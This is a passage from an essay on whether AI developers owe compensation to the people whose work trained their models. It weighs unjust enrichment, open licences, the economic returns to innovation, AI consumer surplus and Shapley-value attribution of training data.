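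Cullity's version of the principle also points to a limited debt, because he thinks only the benefits that a scheme aims at count. In one of his examples, fishermen clean up a polluted lake, and one of them refuses to help. If this man later finds treasure inside a fish, the others can complain that he shares in the healthier fish without helping, but the treasure is irrelevant to their complaint. Programmers answered forum questions to get bugs fixed, so the usefulness of their answers for training AI models seems much like the treasure. The comparison works less well for Wikipedia, whose founders wanted people to use its articles for any purpose.

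Cullity also asks what would happen if we treated every similar demand alike. He imagines elves who repair his shoes well overnight and leave a fair bill. If he had to pay, everyone would have to pay for every unrequested service that was worth its price, and commerce would become very inefficient. Likewise, if anyone who made money with the help of a free web page had to pay its author, teachers, plumbers and programmers would have to pay as well as AI developers, and nearly everyone would probably be worse off. But a rule that the heaviest users must help pay for a site's servers would easily pass Cullity's test.

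### Unjust enrichment

In law, someone claiming *unjust enrichment* usually has to show that the defendant gained something at the claimant's expense and that nothing justifies keeping it. If a bank pays $5,000 into your account by mistake, you have to return it even though you did nothing wrong. A contract or a gift, by contrast, justifies keeping a gain.

Courts rarely make people pay for incidental benefits. In *Edinburgh and District Tramways v Courtenay* (1909), the Scottish judge Lord Dunedin gave the example of a man whose heating also warms his neighbour's house. He thought it would be absurd for the man to ask the neighbour to help with the coal bill. Courts are also reluctant to award payment to people who provide a service unasked when they could have agreed a price first. Arneson argues similarly about fair play that if you could have negotiated but chose not to, the benefit you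 provided is a gift.

The date of a contribution is important. A programmer who answered a question in 2014 couldn't have negotiated with AI laboratories that did not yet exist. Large websites can now block crawlers or ask for a licence fee, so developers have a better case for treating what those sites leave open as a gift. But a site like Wikipedia can't put up a barrier without undermining its purpose.

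In *Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment*, Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan (2025) argue that developers must pay because creators did not give their work as a gift. They think copyright offers only two outcomes, both bad. If training infringes copyright, damages and injunctions could end the industry, and if it is fair use, creators get nothing. Under their proposal, developers would pay roughly the market value of the work, but creators couldn't stop them from using it. Whether people gave their work as a gift varies greatly from case to case.

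Herman Melville died in 1891, and the copyright on *Moby-Dick* expired long ago, so anyone may profit from the book. Melville loses nothing when a developer gains from training on it. Volunteers at Project Gutenberg, a free online library, did spend time digitizing and proofreading the book, but they chose to give the result away.

Stack Overflow's licence lets anyone reuse an answer if they credit its author and share adaptations on the same terms. That permission justifies an AI developer's gain if the developer meets the conditions. If the developer doesn't meet them, the author's complaint is that it broke the licence. Courts generally won't use unjust enrichment to rewrite an agreement that already covers the matter.

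A food blogger who lives off advertising has a better claim than either. She let people read her recipes for free because search engines sent her visitors, so her work was hardly a gift in the ordinary sense. If a chatbot now gives out her recipes and the visitors stop coming, she can also show that the developer gained at her expense. But nobody promised her those visitors. Someone who mows a neighbour's lawn in the hope of being hired usually can't demand payment when the neighbour hires somebody else. The blogger's claim is much stronger if she had stated that AI crawlers weren't allowed on her site and the developer copied her recipes anyway.

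American courts have mostly avoided these questions because federal copyright law overrides, or *preempts*, state-law claims that protect equivalent rights. Ziff Davis, which publishes technology and gaming sites, sued OpenAI for unjust enrichment as well as copyright infringement. A federal court dismissed the unjust enrichment claim in December 2025 and barred Ziff Davis from refiling it, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*. Sookman (2025) notes in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* that the court followed a 2024 decision against programmers who had sued GitHub over AI training. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan hope to avoid preemption by treating training as a separate stage from collecting data and producing answers, but these rulings make that strategy less likely to work.

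Reddit has done better against Anthropic, which it sued in a California state court in June 2025 over the scraping of its users' posts. Anthropic had the case moved to federal court. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims* reports that the federal judge held that copyright law did not preempt Reddit's claims and that they could proceed in state court. According to Mondaq, the unjust enrichment claim survived because Reddit alleged that Anthropic had bypassed technical safeguards. The judge decided which court should hear the case, not whether Anthropic owes anything. Any money would go to Reddit rather than to the users who wrote the posts, as with its Google deal.

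### What contributors agreed to

Many people who share their work online use a standard licence published by the non-profit Creative Commons. One licence lets anyone reuse a work if they credit its author. Another adds *share-alike*, the condition that adaptations carry the same licence, and a third forbids commercial use. An author who picks a licence that allows commercial use has agreed that other people may make money from the work.

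It's less clear whether this agreement covers AI training. Furendal points out that Stack Overflow's users accepted its terms long before they had heard of training data. When the company sold AI developers access to their answers, it cited those terms in response to complaints. The Prindle Institute's *Who Should Own the Products of Generative AI?* considers the argument that people who post online have tacitly consented to any use, and calls it short-sighted because generative AI is so new. Williams adds that a film producer might discuss a Sherlock Holmes film with Arthur Conan Doyle's estate as a courtesy, but a developer cannot ask everyone whose writing it uses.

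These objections are more convincing for some contributors than for others. If you lend your neighbour a ladder to clean his gutters, you haven't agreed to let him rent it out. Someone who clicked through a forum's terms in 2009 is more like that lender than someone who chose a licence that allows reuse for any purpose. The licence permits uses the contributor never thought of, although they may have attached conditions.

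Contributors have the most reason to feel cheated when developers ignore the conditions attached to their work. Creative Commons' *CC signals* explains that a Creative Commons licence is a copyright licence, so its conditions apply only when someone needs permission under copyright law. If training is fair use, a developer doesn't need the licence and can ignore its conditions. A Wikipedia editor may have offered years of work in return for credit, and the developer could then lawfully use it without giving any. She would have no legal claim, but the developer couldn't honestly say that she gave her work unconditionally.

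### The exchange of content for traffic

Creative Commons has been trying to close this gap since June 2025, when it announced a project called CC signals. The project was meant to let people who look after large collections state what they wanted from AI developers in return for using those collections. Options included credit, money, support for the wider commons, and a requirement that the resulting AI system be open. *CC Signals* (2025) gives the aims as "reciprocity, recognition, and sustainability".

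These were requests, and developers could refuse them. By April 2026 Creative Commons had decided that this was too weak. Its *Update on CC Signals* (2026) announced that it would address the conditions that had made creators' preferences "so easy to ignore". The following month, its *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) said that attribution must be a requirement. It also proposed a legal tool for libraries, archives and similar bodies to set terms for access to their collections. Heavy bulk users might face more conditions, while research, preservation and other public-interest uses would be exempt.

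Creative Commons calls this a "real paradigm shift", and it is in tension with the organisation's view that ideas and facts belong to everyone and that machine analysis is a legitimate extension of human inquiry. Terms that go beyond copyright could restrict uses that copyright leaves free. Creative Commons defends the shift on practical grounds, arguing that a narrower restriction might leave more of the web open than the barriers that already shut out archivists along with AI companies.

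In October 2026 Lisa Macpherson of Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, and Anna Tumadóttir of Creative Commons proposed principles for protecting the commons. They argue that the open web rested on a bargain in which creators and publishers supplied content in return for acknowledgement and traffic from platforms, and that this bargain has broken down. They worry that private deals will replace it, benefiting large developers and copyright owners and "shutting out everybody else".

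The bargain was real in that both sides kept it going. Search engines sent visitors, and publishers hired people to make their pages easier for Google to find. But nobody signed anything, and OpenAI was never part of it. A more accurate complaint against OpenAI is that it used pages that publishers had left open for search engines, without sending the publishers visitors in return.

Google changed the terms of its bargain with publishers by answering more questions itself, and publishers had little choice but to accept. In 2025 a site could keep its text out of Google's AI summaries only by also giving up the preview text in ordinary search results, or by leaving Google search altogether. That seems unfair, and it is a good reason to require separate controls for AI summaries and ordinary search. But it doesn't follow that Google owes money for everything it copied earlier, since publishers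 received visitors in return at the time.

### Gifts that become valuable

In April 1993 CERN, the European physics laboratory, put the software for the World Wide Web in the public domain. Companies have since made trillions of dollars from the web, and few people think they owe CERN a share. A gift doesn't create a debt just because the recipient profits from it. If OpenAI went bankrupt, the people who wrote its training data wouldn't be expected to share the losses, so it would be odd if they were automatically entitled to share the profits.

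Companies can still show gratitude. When Red Hat, which sold a version of Linux, went public in August 1999, it invited many of the programmers who had contributed to free software to buy shares at the offering price of $14. The shares closed at about $52 on the first day. Some programmers couldn't take up the offer because the broker judged them unsuitable investors. Making the offer was still a decent thing to do, even though the programmers had no right to it.

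Some people fear that payment would discourage free sharing, an effect economists call *crowding out*. In a classic study, *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, Mellström and Johannesson (2008) offered some Swedish students about $7 to become blood donors. Among women, the share who agreed fell from 52 percent without payment to 30 percent with it, but recovered when they could give the money to charity. Payment made no significant difference among men. However, Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2013) reviewed 19 incentives tested outside the laboratory, such as gift cards and days off work, and found that 18 increased blood donations.

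Neither study applies closely to somebody who learns that a company will pay for an answer she posted years ago. Evidence from online communities is more relevant. In an experiment on the German-language Wikipedia, Gallus (2017) gave purely symbolic awards to randomly chosen new editors, and about 20 percent more of them stayed active than in a group without awards. Recognition therefore seems to encourage volunteers, though this doesn't show that money would discourage them.

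Unpaid use by AI companies may discourage sharing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes a "sucker effect", in which people become reluctant to contribute because they don't want others to take advantage of them. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert et al., 2024) found a similar reaction on Unsplash, a site where photographers give away their pictures. In 2020 Unsplash released 25,000 of the pictures as a dataset for AI research. Photographers whose work was included then left the site at a higher rate than the others and uploaded new pictures more slowly, and professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs. These photographers had already agreed to free commercial use, so they evidently saw AI training as something different.

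On this evidence, the fear of crowding out is a weak reason for developers to give nothing back, but a better reason to be careful about tiny individual payments. A volunteer who receives 40 cents for ten years of answers may well feel more insulted than one who is thanked.

### Credit, upkeep and open access

The most common requirement of open licences is credit, and developers could give much more of it. They often say that a language model can't credit its sources. Creative Commons replies that this results from design choices, and that credit is already feasible when a chatbot looks up specific pages while answering a question. The reply is right about looked-up pages but less convincing about what a model learned in training, because a sentence about the boiling point of water may draw on thousands of pages, and no redesign would make a list of them useful to a reader. Even when credit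 is given, it helps a blogger only if people click on the link.

Helping with upkeep is a more natural way to do one's part in a scheme like Wikipedia. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) criticises developers for treating the commons as a resource they can exploit forever without cost or harm. Training doesn't use up an article, but volunteers' time and the money for servers are limited. Arneson points out that in costly schemes generally, when some beneficiaries don't pay their share, the others have to pay more.

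The political theorist Chris Armstrong makes a similar argument about forests in *Fairness, Free-Riding and Rainforest Protection*. The whole world benefits from the carbon that rainforests store, but the countries that protect them give up opportunities to develop the land, so he argues that outsiders should share the cost. On this model, AI developers would owe a contribution based on what it costs to maintain a commons, and the amount wouldn't rise with their profits. The Wikimedia Foundation already sells heavy users fast, reliable access to its content, and its customers include Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. A developer that pays its share through this service has a good answer to the charge of free riding on Wikipedia, but not on the thousands of smaller projects that have nothing to sell.

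Open access to models would suit people who chose share-alike licences, because they wanted others to pass on improvements as freely as they had received the original. Developers sometimes say they give back by making their models open. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* objects that these models often remain closed to outside scrutiny and that the people who supplied the content get too little credit. A model with published weights and a full list of its training sources would come much closer to what a share-alike programmer wanted, but it would not help the food blogger, who needs visitors.

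## Whether technological progress has already repaid society

A developer may already have repaid any debt to society through the benefits of its technology. The food blogger who lost her visitors may save hours each month by doing her accounts with a chatbot, and she might one day take a drug designed with the help of AI. The fourth premise of the case for compensation is that such benefits have not settled the debt.

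Some people argue that innovators have already repaid the public, probably with more than it was due. Innovators keep only a small part of the value they create, they say, because competitors copy them and prices fall. In their view, the rest goes to customers, who get cheaper and better products, and to later inventors, who get new knowledge to build on.

Only benefits that AI developers produce can count towards what they owe. Penicillin and cheap steel made almost everyone better off, but OpenAI produced neither. The objection that technological progress has already repaid society therefore needs evidence about AI in particular, whereas the best-known figures describe the whole economy.

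### How much innovators keep

The most cited figure comes from *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), by the Yale economist William Nordhaus. Schumpeterian profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are the profits firms earn from innovating, beyond an ordinary return on their capital.

In Nordhaus's model, suppose a firm finds a way to cut the cost of making a lamp from $100 to $90. If nobody could copy the method, the firm could keep charging almost $100 and keep nearly the whole $10. But rivals can usually imitate part of it, so the firm has to pass most of the saving on to its customers, and its advantage shrinks as patents expire and competitors catch up. Using data on American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001, Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 7 percent of the saving at first, and judged that this share then shrank by about 20 percent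 a year. The lamp maker would earn an extra 70 cents per lamp in the first year and 56 cents in the second, while customers would benefit for as long as people made lamps that way.

A simplified version of the calculation gives the innovator's share of the total benefit as

share = a × r / (r + d)

where a is the share kept at first (0.07), d is the rate at which it shrinks (0.20) and r is the discount rate, which makes later benefits count for less than earlier ones. With a discount rate of 9 percent, the result is about 2.2 percent, the figure Nordhaus reported. With a rate of 3 percent, it would be below 1 percent.

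Within months, the economics blog Cafe Hayek used the estimate much as critics of compensation do now. Its post *What a Bargain!* (2004) concluded that society pays "a paltry $2.20" for every $100 of benefit from innovation. This is slightly misleading, because customers also pay the innovators' wages and an ordinary return to their investors, which Nordhaus didn't count as Schumpeterian profits. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, extended the estimate to major industries and again found that innovators capture a tiny fraction of the social return. The title refers to an alchemist who expects to get rich by making gold, forgetting that gold will become cheap once people can make it.

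Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, took a different approach. They imagined that the United States stopped all research and development for one year and then carried on as before. The country would save that year's research spending, about 2.7 percent of GDP, but it would reach every later level of income a year late. With growth of 1.8 percent a year, incomes would be 1.8 percent lower in each future year than they would otherwise have been. The ratio of benefit to cost is then

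(g / r) / (x / y) = (0.018 / 0.05) / 0.027 = 13.3

where g is growth, r is the discount rate and x/y is research spending as a share of GDP. Each dollar of research therefore produces about $13 of benefits on average. The figure falls to $4.90 if the benefits take 20 years to arrive, and to $4 if the cost includes all the new machinery needed to put ideas to use. Jones and Summers also give reasons why it might be too low, such as improvements in health that GDP leaves out.

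These results make it very likely that innovation in general benefits the public far more than it benefits innovators. But they apply as much to the people whose knowledge went into AI models as to those who built the models. Jones and Summers counted university and government research, much of which is now training data. If innovators usually receive only a few cents for each dollar of benefit, earlier inventors also received only a small share of the value they created, and Wikipedia's editors were paid nothing. A developer that wants credit for the spillovers it produces should also subtract the ones it received.

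### Why AI may differ from the average

Nordhaus averaged over an economy in which most firms face many competitors, but only a few companies can build the strongest AI models, partly because of the cost. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026) calls computing power the most significant bottleneck to competition, but also describes a dramatic increase in the use of efficient open models.

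In *On the Production and Dissemination of Knowledge in the AI Era*, the economist Cyril Hedoin expects developers to use this position to raise prices, which businesses will have to accept once they depend on the product. Economists call this a *hold-up problem*. For example, a firm that has rebuilt its accounting around one supplier's system can't easily refuse when the supplier doubles the fee.

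Based on consumer spending so far, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Competition in Generative AI* that competition will let consumers keep a large share of the benefits of AI unless differences in quality between models grow substantially. They studied card payments by 174 million American consumers and found that only about 2.9 percent were paying for a major AI service in April 2026. Depending on the provider, between 20 and 45 percent of subscribers were still paying a year after subscribing, a lower rate than for many other subscriptions, and people switched more often around the release of new models. Businesses may find it harder to switch, however, and the leading developers are trying to gain a substantial lead in quality.

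Profits are still small. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Its operating margin in the second quarter was 19 percent, but only when employees' share-based pay and some donations are excluded from costs.

The companies' owners have done much better than these accounts suggest, because share prices depend on expected profits. According to Parekh, investors valued Anthropic at about $1.2 trillion and OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in late November 2026. If that $2.45 trillion were 2.2 percent of the total benefit, the share Nordhaus's innovators kept, the two companies would have to produce benefits worth about $111 trillion, roughly what the whole world produces in a year. This is possible, since the benefits would arrive over decades and in many countries.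 But investors may expect the two companies to keep a much larger share. They may also be making the alchemist's mistake and overestimating future profits.

### What users gain

Most people pay nothing for chatbots, so sales don't measure how much they benefit. Economists can instead measure how much money people would want in return for giving a service up. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis, 2018) develops this approach for free digital services such as search engines and Facebook.

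For AI, the researchers asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for one month in exchange for a single, randomly chosen sum. The share who refuse at each price forms a demand curve, and the area under it is the average sum people would need to give up the tools. In an early version of the curve, shown in slides by the economist Avinash Collis, only 56 percent of users preferred to keep their AI tools when offered $1, but 12 percent still did at $400.

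In August 2025, Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in the Wall Street Journal that generative AI gave Americans $97 billion in consumer surplus in 2024 and brought OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google about $7 billion in American revenue (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI*, 2025). They calculated the surplus by multiplying 82.3 million users by $98 a month over 12 months. On these figures, Collis notes, about 93 percent of the gains went to consumers.

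Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, found that the average American user in March 2026 would need to be paid $124.50 to go without AI for a month, which implies a total value to American users of $172 billion a year. A later update, Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, raises the annual total to $183 billion for July 2026. The increase came from new users, as the average value per user fell slightly.

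The average is much higher than what a typical user gains. Half of users would have given up AI for a month for about $11, while 12 percent refused even $500, the highest offer. Counted at $500 each, those who refused account for about $60 of the monthly average, nearly half. The total may be an underestimate, because some of them would have refused far more. But a contributor who uses a chatbot is more likely to gain $137 a year (12 times the median) than the $1,494 that the average implies.

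Nobody in the AI survey had to give anything up, and people may answer differently when the choice is real. In the earlier Facebook research, the economists did pay some participants to stay off the site for a month. The survey also measures what AI is worth given today's alternatives. If chatbots have drawn people away from public forums, a programmer now has fewer recent forum answers to fall back on, so she would want more money to give up her chatbot. Part of her measured gain may then reflect the loss of the forum.

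The 93 percent figure also shouldn't be used for 2026, because revenue has grown faster than consumer surplus. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion a year in August, based on recent sales. By late November it was about $151 billion on Parekh's figures. This revenue can't be compared directly with Americans' $183 billion in consumer surplus, because it comes from all over the world, much of it from businesses, and most of it goes on chips and other costs. A fair comparison would add what businesses and foreign consumers gain, which nobody has measured as a whole.

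Some of those gains appear to be large. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examines a Chinese e-commerce site that built AI into the software its sellers use. Monthly sales rose by about 52 percent among adopters with annual sales below 5 million yuan, and the smallest firms gained the most proportionally. The researchers found that the market grew, so adopters were not merely taking sales from other sellers.

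The economist Paul Krugman has argued that AI does nothing for most Americans. Smith (2026) replies in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* that Krugman overlooks the benefits to consumers and public finances, as well as the construction jobs at data centres. The surveys support Smith's point about consumers, although a typical benefit of $11 a month would make little difference to anyone's life.

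### What developers give away

Consumer surveys leave out benefits to people who never use a chatbot. The best example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that laboratories around the world have filled since 1971, often after months or years of work on a single protein. In 2022 DeepMind and a European research institute published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, free for anyone to use. The field that supplied the data got predictions in return that were probably worth more to it than any licence fee. DeepMind was less generous in 2024, when it described AlphaFold 3 without releasing the code. It made the code available for academic use after scientists protested.

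Developers have also published mathematical proofs that their models helped find. A published proof is a public good, so the mathematicians whose papers helped train the models can use it too.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are a more complicated case. Users need expensive hardware to run the largest ones, and the developer may stop releasing new versions. The blog Data Leverage Short Posts describes the knowledge in AI models as a "quasi-public good", which could still become fully public or fully enclosed. Releasing a model's weights may count in favour of the company that made it, but a release by DeepSeek, for example, doesn't reduce what OpenAI owes.

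### The case for free use

Economists have a separate reason to doubt that developers should pay for knowledge, even if the public has received little so far. Because knowledge is non-rival, letting one more person use it costs almost nothing, and any price above that cost keeps out some people who would have benefited. Suppose a database is worth $1 million to a large developer, $20,000 to a university laboratory and $50 to a hobbyist. An owner who must charge everyone the same price will set it close to $1 million, so the laboratory and the hobbyist will go without.

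Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that information should be free apart from the cost of passing it on, because people will then make the best use of it. But he added that free information gives nobody a commercial reason to produce it. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) describes this conflict between access and incentives as the core problem of American intellectual property law.

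Free access is even more valuable when knowledge leads to further knowledge. In Paul Romer's 1990 model of economic growth, a patent stops rivals from making the patented product, but any researcher may study the design and use what she learns to invent something else. Growth comes from this free use. A fee for learning from old designs would slow research, and by the same reasoning a fee for training on published science could slow the discoveries that AI models help make.

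In 1991, Suzanne Scotchmer examined the conflict between earlier and later inventors. Suppose one firm spends $60 million on an invention that earns $40 million by itself but makes possible a second invention, which costs another firm $50 million and earns $100 million. Society gains $30 million from having both. The first firm will not invest if the second pays it nothing, because it would lose $20 million, and the second will not invest if it has to pay the first more than $50 million. Any fee between $20 million and $50 million would allow both inventions, but the firms have to agree on one, often before anyone knows what the second invention will be worth.

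The case for free use is strongest for knowledge that already exists, because paying for a 2014 forum answer now can't affect whether it was written. Incentives matter for future work, since an author who expects to lose her readers to a chatbot may not write the next book. Even then, payment doesn't have to come from a charge for each use. Romer's model implies that the market produces too little research because researchers aren't paid for helping later researchers. A research subsidy would correct this while leaving the results free.

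The efficiency argument also applies much less to a tax on profits than to a licence fee. A licence fee discourages a developer from using another archive, while a profits tax doesn't depend on how many archives the developer uses. Hedoin favours such a tax for roughly this reason, since he thinks private companies must develop AI but finds it hard to make them pay for the knowledge they train on. A high enough tax could still discourage investment, but that is a familiar argument about taxing companies and has little to do with the special properties of knowledge.

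### What happens when developers pay

In a recent theoretical model, Dai and colleagues consider creators who own their work outright and sell it to a single AI company. With only one buyer, the price is too low to encourage as much good work as would be best for society. The company also prefers typical material, which is more useful for predicting other material, so the shortfall is greatest for the most original creators, an effect they call the "originality penalty". If they are right, strong copyright wouldn't fully solve the problem its supporters want it to solve, and creators would need to bargain as a group.

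*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a site such as Shutterstock, where customers can buy a photographer's picture or have an AI system make one. The AI system learns from the pictures of two photographers, one better than the other. If the site doesn't pay for training data, it has to price photographs so that the weaker photographer still sells some, because otherwise she would leave and take her pictures with her. If the site has to share its AI revenue with the photographers, she will stay even if she sells nothing, so the site raises the price of photographs, customers switch to AI, and her sales fall to zero.

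The contributor is still better off, because her share of the AI revenue is worth more than the sales she lost. The total benefit also rises, since more customers get pictures that match what they wanted. But customers are worse off, because the site charges them everything an AI picture is worth to them. In this model, paying contributors reduces the consumer surplus that supporters of the repayment objection count as society's reward.

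The result depends on whether the photographer can withdraw her pictures, as she might when a licence expires. People whose web pages a developer has already copied usually cannot do this. The developer already has no reason to protect their sales, so paying them would not remove any protection.

### The translator's loss

Technological progress can greatly benefit the public and still leave some people much worse off. Suppose a translator loses $10,000 a year in commissions because her clients now use AI, and gains $500 a year from free AI tools. Twenty-five other people each gain $500 a year and lose nothing. Together the 26 people are $3,000 a year better off, but the translator is $9,500 a year worse off.

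In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed that a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off. This case passes their test, because each of the 25 could give the translator $380 a year and keep $120. But the test doesn't require them to pay, and Kaldor thought whether they should was a political question. The economist Amartya Sen later objected that the test is either redundant or unconvincing. If the winners do pay, everyone gains and the test is unnecessary. If they don't, the translator is still worse off, even though they could have paid.

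The result also depends on how much the other people gain. If each of the 25 gained the average amount from the March 2026 survey, they would gain about $37,000 in total and could easily compensate her, but if each gained the median amount, the total would be about $3,400 and they could not.

The same problem arises for a whole economy. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, includes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. In that scenario, GDP is 32.4 percent higher than it would have been without AI, while workers' share of income falls from 60 percent to 45.2 percent. Tabarrok (2026) stresses in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* that these two changes cancel out, so workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without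 AI.

He is right that workers can receive a smaller share of income without earning less. But in this scenario, if GDP without AI is 100, workers get about 60 in total with or without AI, while capital owners' income rises from 40 to nearly 73. Nearly one in five cognitive workers would also be unemployed, so some would lose a lot of income even though the total for workers barely changed. Capital owners could compensate the unemployed many times over, but the scenario doesn't include such payments.

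If the translator was owed something, her loss shows that other people's gains have not repaid her, but none of this proves that anyone owes her money.

*Dream machine* (2026) reports creators' argument that unlicensed training transfers wealth from many working artists to a few technology platforms. In the translator's case, much of the $10,000 stays with her former clients, who now pay less for translation. If she claimed the whole amount from the developer, she would be seeking money that it mostly never received.

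### Whether the losers are the contributors

The evidence suggests that the people who lose income to AI are only partly the same people whose work trained it, so a single payment may not settle both complaints.

Losses from AI are still hard to find across the American economy. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve staff, describes the effects on the labour market as small and somewhat mixed. It also finds small effects on productivity, so most of the economy-wide gains are still to come.

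Studies of particular groups have found clearer losses. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to compare workers in jobs more and less exposed to AI. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed jobs, such as programming, had fallen by about 13 percent since late 2022 relative to less exposed jobs. Employment among older workers in the same jobs had not fallen in a similar way. Other causes, such as higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology companies, may explain part of the gap, though the researchers tried to account for them.

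Most of these young people can't have contributed much. A programmer who was 24 in 2025 was 13 in 2014, when Stack Overflow was near its peak. Most of the people who wrote the answers are older, and many have kept their jobs and now use AI to work faster. If AI developers paid everyone who contributed to programming forums, much of the money would go to experienced programmers and very little to graduates who can't find a first job.

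Translation is a closer match, but not an exact one. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes estimated in 2025 that the United States would have added about 28,000 more translating jobs between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. Many of the earlier translation systems learned from European Parliament and United Nations proceedings translated by salaried staff, whom the public had already paid for the work. Many of the people losing commissions, however, are freelancers. Today's language models also learn from published books and websites, so some freelancers have now lost work to systems trained on their own translations.

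Stock photographers and illustrators are probably the clearest example of people who both contributed to AI and could lose business to it. Image generators learned from their pictures, and their customers can now use a generator instead. An electrician who wires data centres, by contrast, may gain from AI without having contributed any training data.

Contributors can also harm each other without any AI developer's involvement. Data Leverage Short Posts gives the example of a consultant on Django, a tool for building websites, who spends a year writing an excellent free guide to it. The guide benefits the public, but her friends who are also Django consultants may have to find other work.

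### Which debts the benefits can cancel

Set-off works only when two parties owe each other something. A bookshop that owes a customer a $20 refund can deduct $20 she owes the shop. It can't refuse the refund because she once paid $10 for a novel that was worth $50 to her. The $40 difference is consumer surplus, which customers don't owe to shops.

Like the bookshop, a developer that owes an author for copying her book can't cancel the debt by pointing out that she uses its chatbot, let alone that other people do. Someone who has never written anything can use the free chatbot on the same terms, so it can't be payment for her book. The developer could cancel part of the debt by offering her something extra in exchange, such as a free subscription for authors, if she accepted. Otherwise the repayment objection fails against individuals with a valid claim, as it does against the Wikimedia Foundation's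 request for help with its server costs.

The objection is much stronger against a claim on behalf of society as a whole. If everyone is an heir to accumulated knowledge, a benefit open to everyone is a sensible way to compensate them. The heirs want a share of what the inheritance yields, and consumer surplus is such a share. American users alone appear to gain well over $100 billion a year, while Anthropic had yet to make an operating profit in the first half of 2026. It is therefore not reasonable to say that developers have given society nothing in return for its knowledge.

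But society's claim could revive. The heirs to its knowledge include people in countries where developers don't offer their models, and people who can't afford the better versions. Users' large share also depends on competition, which a developer with a lasting lead could escape. The public would then have a much better argument for a larger share than it has now, though the author's claim for her book would not change.

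## Tracing a model's value to individual contributors

The fifth premise of the case for compensation is that somebody can work out who should receive what. A novelist whose book a developer copied without permission may have a valid claim, but if she wants a share of the profits, someone has to determine how large it should be. Nobody can yet measure the share due to training data as a whole, and even if a court or a parliament fixed it, the people who wrote the data would still have to divide it among themselves.

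### Dividing $100 among three people

Suppose A and B each write an equally good explanation of the same subject, and C writes some code. A model trained on one or both explanations but not the code is worth $60. A model trained on the code alone is worth $20, and a model trained on the code and at least one explanation is worth $100.

One way to value each person's work is to remove it and see how much the model loses. This is the *leave-one-out value*:

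value of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

Here N is the whole group, and v is the worth of a model trained on a group's work. Without A, the model is still worth $100, because B's explanation serves the same purpose. So A gets nothing, and neither does B, for the same reason. Without C, the model is worth $60, so C gets $40. Nobody gets the other $60, even though the model would lose $80 in value if A and B both withdrew.

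The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed another rule in 1953. Imagine that the contributors arrive one at a time and that each receives whatever they add on arrival. The Shapley value is the average of these payments over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S that doesn't include person i, and n is the number of people. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

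Three people can arrive in six orders. A adds $60 in the two orders where A comes first, $80 in the order C, A, B, and nothing in the three orders where B comes before A. A's average is $200 / 6, or about $33.33. B gets the same. C adds $20 in the two orders where C comes first and $40 in the other four, which also averages about $33.33. The three shares add up to the full $100.

Suppose a thousand people have written equivalent explanations. Only the first to arrive adds anything, and each author has about a one in a thousand chance of being first.

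| | Leave-one-out, two explanations | Shapley, two explanations | Shapley, 1,000 explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each author of an explanation | $0 | $33.30 | $0.06 |
| Author of the code | $40 | $33.30 | $40 |
| Left unassigned | $60 | $0 | $0 |

The Shapley value depends on scarcity rather than on quality or effort. Most forum answers about common programming errors have hundreds of near-equivalents, so each would get little credit, even if it were as good as the first one written and had taken as long to write. Somebody who wrote the only public instructions for an obscure printer would get much more credit.

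As with the split between data and compute, the shares depend on who counts as one party. If the thousand authors made a single joint claim, they would receive $70 instead of about $60, because together they could threaten to withhold every explanation from the model. If only A and B had written explanations and A reposted hers under nine other names, her total would rise from $33.30 to about $56, and B's would fall below $6.

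### Estimating contributions without retraining

Calculating Shapley values exactly would require a separate model for every possible group of contributors. Three contributors form eight groups, counting the empty one, and thirty form more than a billion. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) explains that for image generators, exact calculation means training each model and then generating a set of pictures to evaluate it. Leave-one-out values need only one extra model per contributor, but a developer with millions of contributors would still need millions of training runs. The effect of removing one person would also usually be too small to distinguish from random variation between runs.

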